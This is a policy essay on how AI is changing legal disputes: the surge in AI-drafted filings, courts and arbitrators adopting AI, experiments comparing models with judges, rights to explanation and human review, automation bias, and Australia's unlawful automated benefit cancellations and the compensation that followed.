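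Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023, 10.5 per cent of those from 2025 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark used to justify the detector did not include legal text. But the 800 older complaints were legal text, and the detector flagged only one of them, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the later rise. The sample also contains too few complaints by people without lawyers, so the share flagged among their complaints may well be higher.

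State courts hear far more cases than federal courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil suits filed this year in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, not counting debt collection cases. The researchers had to adjust their AI detectors because standard ones are unreliable on legal boilerplate.

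This evidence does not prove that AI caused the rise, and economic hardship may have contributed. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, which supports American state courts, says that consumer debt and defaults have also grown and could be sending more people to court. However, the share of cases without lawyers did not change noticeably during the Great Recession. The recent rise also appears in nearly every state, and mostly in the kinds of case where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts, such as civil rights complaints. It is almost absent from patent cases. AI is probably a large part of the explanation.

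More filings have not led to more victories. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than comparable ones without, but judges dismissed more of them (61.1 per cent against 53.6 per cent). The chatbot may not be the cause, because people who rely on one may have weaker claims to begin with. Shah and Levy found that the overall mix of outcomes had barely changed. Among their cases that ended within 180 days, plaintiffs and defendants without lawyers clearly won fewer than 1 in 100 and settled about a fifth.

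The share of plaintiffs without lawyers fell in the cases most relevant to automated decisions. Cohen-Sasson reports a drop of 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and 3.7 points in immigration cases. Shah and Levy mention benefit appeals among the fastest-growing areas, but their analysis puts Social Security reviews in a group where the share hardly changed. The surge in plaintiffs without lawyers has therefore not visibly reached people who challenge benefit refusals in federal court. It may have reached the agencies' own tribunals, where most of these disputes end and which neither study covers.

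### Complaints about AI filings

Judges' own accounts are more dramatic but less informative, because they show what annoys judges and not how common the problem is. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports a warning to litigants by Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) describes three Florida judges who criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments". *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that the law firm Fisher Phillips counted 49 per cent more employment suits by people without lawyers in 2025. This is an actual count, but the firm sells its services to the employers being sued.

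Chatbots also invent court decisions, and someone then has to confirm that they do not exist. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, quotes law professor Harry Surden's figure of at least 1,000 recorded incidents in which lawyers cited invented cases in federal courts. TechRound reports that judges have fined at least 24 people without lawyers over their use of AI since the second half of 2023. Both figures include only the inventions that somebody caught, so they will rise as judges check more carefully, even if nothing else changes.

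Complaints have risen in Britain, but the cause has not been established. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, used freedom of information requests to obtain three years of monthly figures from a dozen complaints bodies, and found a broad upward trend. He thinks AI is partly responsible but calls the evidence "circumstantial and anecdotal", since none of these bodies seems to have studied AI's role. The ombudsman for English councils and social care, in *News from the Ombudsman* (2026), reported its busiest year on record and said it was still trying to understand why.

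The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms. Its *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* says that a clear AI-assisted submission helps staff get to the point faster, while uncritical use of AI produces rambling documents and invented laws. Some people replied to a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. The service described this as an emerging risk and not yet a major problem. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported in November 2026 that many British public servants blame chatbots for growing backlogs.

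### How courts and arbitrators use AI

Courts were processing cases in bulk long before chatbots. *Managerial Courts*, by Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, describes how Miami's court responded when foreclosure filings rose from about 9,500 to more than 121,000. Judge Jennifer Bailey decided that the court could not "judge our way out". The court hired case managers to read each file first and flag problems on a cover sheet, gave judges a 53-page book of standard instructions, and set up a mediation programme to settle cases without a judge. Engstrom and colleagues expect AI to speed up this kind of work. In Los Angeles, for example, the court and Stanford have announced a project to automate the review of proposed default judgments, which staff attorneys now do by hand.

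So far, courts seem to use AI mostly for routine tasks. A review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen found that court staff use it to classify filings and answer basic questions, and that judges use it for lower-risk work, according to techyes. The newsletter aicounsel cites a 2025 survey in which 17 per cent of US state courts were using generative AI and another 17 per cent planned to start within a year.

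Courts in some countries already use AI in their work on cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, Gentile (2026) notes that China's "smart courts" have handled small civil claims since 2019 and have reportedly reduced backlogs. In 2023, a Colombian judge included his conversation with ChatGPT in a ruling on a child's right to health care. According to aicounsel, Morocco uses AI to draft preliminary judgments in employment and traffic cases.

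Private arbitration has come closest to an AI judge. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large American provider of arbitrators, launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. Its notice, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), says that people remain involved in every decision. The system learned from more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. It assesses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it becomes final, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). By March 2026 it had issued no awards, though the association planned to extend it to other disputes later in the year, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's newsletter. Construction firms that agree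 to a cheap decision on paper are also in a very different position from a disabled person whose care an algorithm has cut.

### If filings triple and each case takes half the time

A court's workload is the number of cases multiplied by the time each one takes. If filings triple and AI halves the time per case, the workload becomes

3 × 0.5 = 1.5

times what it was, so it still rises by half. Suppose a tribunal receives and decides 10,000 cases a year. After the change it receives 30,000 and can decide 20,000, so its queue grows by 10,000 a year. After three years, a new claimant would wait about eighteen months.

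| | AI saves 25% of the time | AI saves 50% | AI saves 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings rise by half | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Filings double | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Filings triple | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The table shows the new workload as a multiple of the old one. If filings triple, the court must cut the time it spends on each case by two-thirds to keep its workload from growing.

Even with AI, courts would find it difficult to keep up with a large rise in filings, because AI speeds up only some of their work. Suppose judges spend 60 per cent of their time reading and writing and 40 per cent hearing people. If AI cut the reading and writing by three-quarters, a case would still take 55 per cent of the old time. If filings tripled, judges would have 20 per cent more work than before even if reading and writing took no time, unless they held fewer or shorter hearings. Shorter hearings are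 one way courts might cut people's rights without changing any rule.

In the federal courts, cases without lawyers rose by 79 per cent and docket entries per case by 38 per cent, so the paperwork from these cases grew to about 2.5 times its earlier volume. Shah and Levy counted it directly in the districts with full records and found a similar rise, of 158 per cent per court by the spring of 2025. To keep this part of the workload level, courts would have to spend about 60 per cent less time on each document. But these cases are still only about a sixth of the civil docket, which helps to explain why there is no visible delay so far.

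A large increase in appeals would also miss most of the people harmed by a faulty system. In the invented benefits system from earlier, 2,000 of the 40,000 wronged people appealed and 1,400 won. If chatbots tripled the number of appeals and 70 per cent still succeeded, the tribunal would correct 4,200 decisions, or 10.5 per cent of the wrong ones, up from 3.5 per cent.

The appeals would be more valuable as evidence of a common fault. If 4,000 of the 6,000 appellants complained about the same calculation, software could group their cases and a judge could examine the calculation once. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British charity mySociety, similarly argues that public bodies facing more complaints should collect better statistics and look for collective fixes instead of answering each person separately. Finding such fixes is easier for a body with power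 to investigate than for a tribunal that can rule only on the case before it.

### AI and human judges on the same case

Early tests of AI on legal work mostly compared it with lawyers. Arbel cites a study in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, spotted problems in contracts about as accurately as junior lawyers and took 8 per cent of the time they did. There have been fewer tests of AI deciding disputes, which is a different task.

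In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) repeated an experiment on a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided an appeal in an invented war crimes case. The researchers varied whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy instead.

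Posner and Saran followed this with *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges in an experiment on which state's law governed a car accident. The model followed the governing law every time, while the judges did so about half the time. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the result is not the limit of what AI can do.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can apply a known rule more consistently than judges do, which matters because immigration judges disagree so widely. They are weaker evidence of how a model would handle appeals against automated decisions. Each experiment tested variations of a single tidy file, whereas a real appellant may have lost half of her payslips. The researchers also knew the legally correct answer because they had written the problem.

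Applying a rule consistently also helps only when the rule is sound. A model that applies the law strictly should catch an agency that ignores its own statute, as happened with Robodebt. But in *Johnson*, the Universal Credit case about early paydays, a strict reading of the regulations would have counted against the mothers who won.

A more useful test would take a random sample of closed tribunal files, ask a panel of experienced judges to decide them without seeing the earlier result, and compare both the AI's answers and the original decisions with the panel's. It should report errors for and against the claimant separately, because a tool could score well overall while refusing too many people.

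### Whether a person has to decide

Some opponents would object to an AI judge even if it passed that test. Frank Pasquale's *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that, in all but trivial or routine cases, people are entitled to explain their case, have a human decide it, hear the reasons and appeal. Pasquale relies partly on Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson's idea of role-reversibility, that whoever judges should also be open to judgment under the same rules. A judge can imagine losing an income because she could lose hers, whereas a program cannot lose anything. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility matters even if it makes decisions no more accurate.

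Pasquale also worries that people will sign these rights away. He imagines a disability scheme that offers an extra $20 a month to anyone who lets a machine-learning program search their social media and stop their benefits without appeal. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that a state cannot avoid due process by writing a weak procedure into the entitlement, but it has allowed companies to send workers and customers to private arbitration. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce bargains like the $20 offer, because poor people will accept them out of need.

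Cary Coglianese, an administrative law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, is more favourable to automation. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), which he wrote with Alicia Lai, argues that software should be compared with human officials as they are, including their fatigue and prejudice, and that government should use it where it does the job better. He attaches conditions, such as a clearly defined goal, good data and proper testing. He and David Lehr also accept that an automated hearing would change a person's right to question the evidence. In a passage Pasquale quotes, they say the only meaningful way to find errors would probably be a proceeding that fully explores the algorithm and its data. Like the expert examinations Citron wanted, such a proceeding would be worth its cost only if it covered everybody the system judges.

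The disagreement is partly about values, but it also depends on what people would get otherwise. A veteran who would wait more than two years for a judge might reasonably prefer a decision today from an accurate program. One compromise would be to let software grant appeals but not reject them, which would shorten the queue and keep a person responsible for every refusal. The government would make some mistaken payments, and it would still need officials who do not simply accept what the software suggests.

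### When the judge's model makes the deployer's mistakes

A second model is useful as a check only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a benefits agency's software cuts 100,000 payments, 8,000 of them wrongly, and a court's model reviews every cut and is right 95 per cent of the time, making 5,000 mistakes. If these fall at random, the court's model misses about 400 of the wrong cuts and the court corrects the other 7,600. If the two models tend to fail on the same cases, the court's model might miss 4,000 of the wrong cuts, and the court would correct only half of them. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the difference, because the court's model is 95 per cent accurate in both situations.

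AI models used by a court and an agency can make the same mistakes if they are built on the same underlying model or trained on the same past decisions. They may also work from the same file. If the agency's record contains only averaged income, for example, a reviewer who accepts the record will reach the same answer as the agency.

Human judges share mistakes too. Dutch courts repeated an error in their childcare benefit rulings, and a model trained on those rulings would have learned it. But a lawyer inside the tax authority objected, and the highest court eventually changed its position. If a model had been deciding the appeals, someone would still have needed the authority and the motive to correct it.

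A court that buys such a tool could reduce the risk by testing it on cases the agency is known to have got wrong, and by having people decide a random sample of the tool's cases without seeing its answers. Neither check is expensive, but the first requires records of the agency's errors, which agencies rarely publish.

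## Do rights to an explanation and a human review catch errors?

Laws in several countries give people the right to question an automated decision without a lawyer or a tribunal. Usually the deployer must explain the decision, have a person review it, or both. This could correct in days an error that a court would take years to reach, depending on what the explanation contains and how carefully the reviewer reads the file.

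### What deployers have to do

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It bars decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, unless the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or a statute allows it. A deployer that relies on consent or a contract must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. If it relies on a statute, as benefits agencies usually do, the statute must provide suitable safeguards, but these need not include all three rights.

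Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which left a gap. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells lenders scores for loan applicants. When a rejected applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the bureau replied that the lender made the decision, but the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe this as a marked tightening of the rule. Many lawyers had thought that Article 22 stopped applying once an official checked the individual case, even if the official tended to trust the computer.

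In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The same court held that the customer could demand an understandable account of which personal data the credit agency had used and how, and that a formula alone was not enough. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

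Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed dropping its general ban and making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states seemed to leave the article unchanged. The governments agreed on their position in October 2026, but members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the wider package, so the present wording is still in force.

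*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers listed high-risk systems, including software for awarding benefits, screening job applicants and scoring credit. It applies even when an official signs the decision, as long as the deployer based the decision on the system's output. But the article gives no right to a review, so a person who spots an error through an explanation has to use another route to get it corrected.

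It is unclear when Article 86 takes practical effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for the listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it did postpone the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. A deployer can therefore argue that no system legally has that status yet.

The deployer has a stronger argument if the software is already in use. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A company that keeps using the same hiring software might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Few people are likely to get one before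 December 2027.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make fully automated decisions without consent, a contract or a special statute, although the older limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The effect of these rules will depend largely on how courts interpret the exception for "meaningful" human involvement. The data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), consulted on draft guidance for the new rules between March and May.

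Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds only federal departments but, unusually, sets duties before a system runs. Each department must complete a questionnaire that rates the system's impact at one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. At every level, the department must explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result.

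In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one before the original took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions and will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the new law drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments, and that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* (2026) lists the remaining rights as notice, an individual explanation, correction of data and meaningful human review.

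California's privacy regulator finished rules in 2025 that let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A company can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Fully automated, including scores that others rely on heavily | Explanation, human intervention, chance to contest | 2018 |
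| EU AI Act Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system | Explanation only | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No meaningful human involvement | Notice, human intervention, chance to contest | February 2026 |
| Canadian directive | Federal decisions made wholly or partly by software | Explanation, and a human decision at the top two impact levels | 2020 |
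| Colorado | Materially influenced by software | Explanation, correction, human review | January 2027 |
| California | Software replaces, or largely replaces, human judgment | Notice, and an opt-out or a human appeal | January 2027 |

### Explanations that help someone dispute a decision

Suppose a bank lends to anybody whose predicted chance of repaying is above 80 per cent, and its model gives an applicant 74 per cent. The bank might tell her that it would have approved €8,000 instead of the €10,000 she asked for. Computer scientists call this recourse. It shows her how to get a different answer, on the assumption that the refusal was correct. Contestability is for an applicant who suspects the refusal was wrong and is looking for evidence that would overturn it.

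Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contesting a decision and use loans as one of their main examples. They argue that researchers have worked far more on recourse, and that the usual tools for explaining a model are little help to someone who wants to contest a decision.

One such tool estimates how each input moves the score for people similar to the applicant. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. If that is as absurd as it looks, the model must be wrong somewhere close to her case. But it could be wrong about someone asking for €12,000 and right about her. Almost every model is wrong somewhere, so the bank can admit that the result is odd and still refuse the loan. Her intuition about what is absurd may also be wrong. A very high income, for example,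 can be a sound reason for a lower score because it sometimes goes with irregular self-employment.

The paper then describes evidence that should persuade a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay. The simplest is proof that the bank used wrong data. Her file may, for example, include a court judgment against another woman with the same name. If she can see the file, prove the mistake and have the model run again on the corrected data, and the new result is 86, the bank can defend its refusal only by questioning its own model.

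She may also have relevant evidence that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a prediction using more evidence makes no more mistakes on average than one using less, if both make the best possible use of their evidence. Nobody has a ready-made model that includes her new contract, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

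The least familiar evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Building a model involves many choices, some of them arbitrary, and another team using the same data could have produced one that was just as accurate overall and treated her differently. Suppose the bank builds 100 such models, of which 65 refuse her and 35 approve. If her data justify a loan, 65 of the models are wrong about her, and if they don't, 35 are wrong. Whichever is true, a model picked at random from this group had a chance of being wrong about her of at least

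min(0.65, 0.35) = 35 per cent.

An applicant who gets the same result from 99 of the 100 models has a much weaker complaint. The figure does not prove that this refusal was wrong, since most of the models also refuse her. It also cannot detect mistakes that all the models share. If every model were trained on the same faulty records, as in the Idaho care-budget case, all 100 might wrongly refuse her and the calculation would give zero.

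Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all of this evidence, because it lets them state their case and requires deployers to correct inaccurate data. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports their view that people can see the data. But the court also suggested that a company might satisfy its duty to explain by saying how far a change in the data would have altered the result, which is close to the recourse explanation that the paper considers inadequate.

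Companies can object that training 100 models is expensive, that repeated test queries may reveal how a model works, and that somebody has to read what applicants send in. The paper answers that a bank that cannot support challenges to a decision should perhaps not automate it.

A harder problem is that the argument assumes both sides want the right answer. That roughly fits a bank, which loses business by refusing a reliable borrower, but not an agency that keeps the money it wrongly reclaims. Under Robodebt, someone who proved that her averaged income was wrong got only her own debt corrected. Challenging the figure also leaves open whether the rule itself is lawful.

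### How often reviewers accept a wrong recommendation

A human reviewer still has to weigh the evidence, but psychologists who studied aircraft crews in the 1990s found that people tend to rely on a computer's suggestion instead of checking for themselves. They called this automation bias. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) reviews the older research and cites a 2012 survey of 74 papers that found the effect fairly consistently across fields such as aviation and medicine.

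The first experiments on public administration, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, seem at first to contradict this. In three Dutch studies with 2,854 participants in total, people played school board members deciding which teachers' contracts to renew. They saw a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance. The researchers told some of them that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. People were not more likely to follow the algorithm in any of the studies. The civil servants in the third study were less likely to, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just filled the news.

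This design compares trust in a computer with trust in a human adviser. It does not measure how many bad recommendations people catch, and a reviewer who trusts both equally may catch very few. The second study also found that participants relied more on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, so human review may remove some errors but keep those that match a prejudice.

Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice have produced worse results. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

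Two studies published in 2025 come closer to the decisions discussed here. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job applicants, with or without advice from a simulated AI. With no advice or neutral advice, they picked applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its advice up to 90 per cent of the time. The European Commission's research centre studied about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

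People trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot, and for half of the doctors the researchers put mistakes into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others.

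Explanations do not reliably help people catch errors. Kazim and Tomlinson describe a 2003 experiment in which people stopped trusting a system after seeing it make mistakes. Once they knew why it might err, they relied on it again, even when it did not deserve their trust. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

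Changing the reviewer's task has worked better. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people followed fewer wrong suggestions if they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, though they disliked working that way. Kazim and Tomlinson also identify workload as a cause of overreliance. People rely on the computer more when they have many tasks or when its answer is hard to verify, and possibly when they have too little to do.

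In all these experiments, the task resembles that of an official who approves recommendations as they arrive. None of them tests what happens after a claimant complains and sends in new documents. A reviewer handling a complaint knows that something may be wrong, so she would probably catch more errors. On the other hand, the researchers planted wrong advice in a large share of cases, and people tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare.

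### A reviewer with six minutes a case

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 automated decisions, of which 80 (8 per cent) are wrong. They have six minutes for each case and overturn 20 decisions (2 per cent). Even if every decision they overturn is wrong, the share of errors they correct is at most

20 ÷ 80 = 25 per cent,

and 60 wrong decisions go out with a person's approval. If five of the 20 were in fact right, the reviewers have corrected 15 errors and created five, which leaves 70 wrong decisions out of 1,000. The error rate has fallen from 8 to 7 per cent.

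The same calculation works for any deployer. The share of errors that review corrects is at most the share of all decisions that reviewers overturn divided by the share of all decisions that are wrong. The deployer already knows how many decisions reviewers overturn, but to estimate how many are wrong, it has to carefully re-examine a random sample.

Reviewing 100,000 decisions at six minutes each takes 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff for a year, and corrects at most 2,000 of the 8,000 errors. If the deployer instead spent a tenth of those hours on 2,000 randomly chosen files, at half an hour each, it would find about 160 wrong decisions. If one faulty rule causes three-quarters of the errors, about 120 of those decisions would be evidence of that rule, and rerunning every past case under the right rule would correct 6,000 errors. The comparison assumes that half an hour is enough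 to recognise a wrong decision and that the deployer is willing to reopen old cases.

A right to review on request reaches fewer people still. The invented benefits system from earlier wrongs 40,000 people a year and corrects 3.5 per cent of those errors through appeals. If a clear notice persuaded 10,000 of them to ask for a review, and reviewers corrected a quarter of these cases, they would fix 2,500 errors, or 6.25 per cent of the total. If the claimants' new evidence helped reviewers correct half, the figure would be 12.5 per cent. Both figures are higher than the tribunal's 3.5 per cent, mainly because the notice leads five times as many people to challenge the decision.

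### Fewer court cases, or a signature on a bad decision

Supporters of these rights can point to reviewers who overturn decisions. Without a judge's ruling, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed most of the refusals appealed to them, and Michigan officials reversed nearly all the MiDAS fraud findings they re-examined. An explanation can also help in court, where English claimants often lose because they lack evidence about how a system works.

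Critics argue that a human reviewer mainly makes a weak decision look sound. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems and let agencies shift blame to the officials who oversee them. He wanted agencies to show, before they use a system, that the planned oversight works.

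Deployers can also avoid the British and Californian rules, and to some extent Article 22, by hiring human reviewers, because these rules stop applying once a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder in the EU, and the "materially influence" test should make it harder in Colorado.

In judicial review, a claimant can argue that an official who copied the computer's answer ignored relevant facts, failed to use her own judgment or did not make proper enquiries. Kazim and Tomlinson think existing English law covers all these failings, though no court had applied it to automation bias when they wrote. The claimant would have to prove that the official deferred to the software, and a single signed decision is little evidence of that. Figures for thousands of cases would be better evidence, for example if they showed that reviewers changed 2 per cent of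 decisions when 8 per cent were wrong, but the deployer holds them.

The number of appeals can fall because a review corrects errors or because it discourages people from appealing. Most British disability claimants who are turned down at the compulsory reconsideration never appeal, although tribunals find for most of the people they hear. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, but some of those the review discouraged would probably have won.

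A deployer could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing cases it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto scans of luggage. If reviewers overturn 25 of 100 planted cases, the deployer can estimate that they miss about three-quarters of real errors. Under the EU's AI Act, from December 2027, developers of listed high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, and deployers must choose overseers with the training and authority to intervene. Neither duty requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

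## How well do ombudsmen, dispute bodies and compensation funds work?

Four arrangements fall between a deployer's own review, which is quick but not independent, and a court, which is independent but slow. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies. An outside dispute body reconsiders decisions that a company has made about its users. Payment rules require banks to investigate and refund errors, and a no-fault fund pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. All four are in place before anyone is harmed, but most act only when somebody makes a claim.

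### A law that the software never followed

Since 2018 Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments, job searches or other compulsory tasks. Employment companies under government contract record most of the failures. People with enough demerits enter a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' and the third cancels the payment, so that they have to reapply and get nothing for four weeks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, imposes the penalties.

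Until April 2022, officials who found no reasonable excuse for the third failure had to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, and officials also had to consider whether cancelling was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, concluded in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that 985 payment cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024 were unlawful. When an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment at once, without the further decision the law required from the official. Nobody had changed the software to allow for that decision. The cancellations affected 964 people, 46 per cent of whom were Indigenous Australians, compared with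 16 per cent of everyone using the employment service.

The mistake began while DEWR was drafting the law. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording required. Services Australia noticed that the new wording no longer included "must" and told DEWR it was "critically important" to discuss the change. DEWR replied that it did not intend any process to change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Both agencies' quality checks tested whether officials had followed the guidance and whether the software followed its own business rules, but Anderson could not establish that anyone had compared the software with the statute.

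Outside lawyers spotted the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. Anderson thought DEWR knew enough to act in March. He wrote that by continuing, it had passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself. DEWR did not publicly announce the pause at the time, and it did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. A separate automated rule cancelled another 45 people's payments before DEWR paused it too.

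### Who got their money back

DEWR contacted the affected people in June 2025, eleven months after the pause. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* explains how it then decided whom to pay. Reviewers read the old files, and if the original decision had ignored relevant information in them, DEWR repaid the lost benefit without asking for a claim. If the files contained too little information, or the reviewers thought the cancellation was justified, DEWR invited the person to send more.

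By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). About 63 per cent of the people affected had therefore been paid within six months of DEWR's first letter. Most people were paid when DEWR worked from its own records, but when it left the next step to the 313 or so people outside the group of 651, only 54 of them, about one in six, sent in more information.

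Anderson still found the process neither fair nor reasonable. In its first letter, DEWR did not tell people when or why it had cancelled their payment, although some cancellations were three years old. Anyone who had borrowed money to get through the four weeks had to make a separate claim. He also objected to reviewers asking whether a lawful decision would have cancelled the payment anyway. Even if it would have, DEWR had unlawfully left people without money for food and rent.

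The 964 people are a small part of the problem. Another fault cancelled payments about two days early when people did not contact employment services again within four weeks. Economic Justice Australia, a group of legal centres, estimates that the government unlawfully cancelled about 310,000 people's payments between 2020 and 2024, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). If that estimate is right, the 604 people repaid by December 2025 were about 0.2 per cent of those affected.

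For these other cases, DEWR has instead been emailing people since October 2026 to invite them to claim under its *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*. People without an invitation can also apply. A written statement is usually enough to recover the lost benefit, and claims for other losses of up to A$250 need little evidence. DEWR aims to decide within 90 days.

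Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) puts the number invited at more than 50,000. DEWR says it is sending invitations in batches, but its pages give no total. If 50,000 people were invited and responded at the same rate as the 313, about 8,600 would claim. The actual number could be much higher, since the new form is simpler and covers all losses at once, as Anderson had recommended. DEWR is not trying to reach everyone. Its *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) said it would concentrate on those most likely to have lost out, and would consider whether someone had found a job or was receiving another payment when the cancellation took effect.

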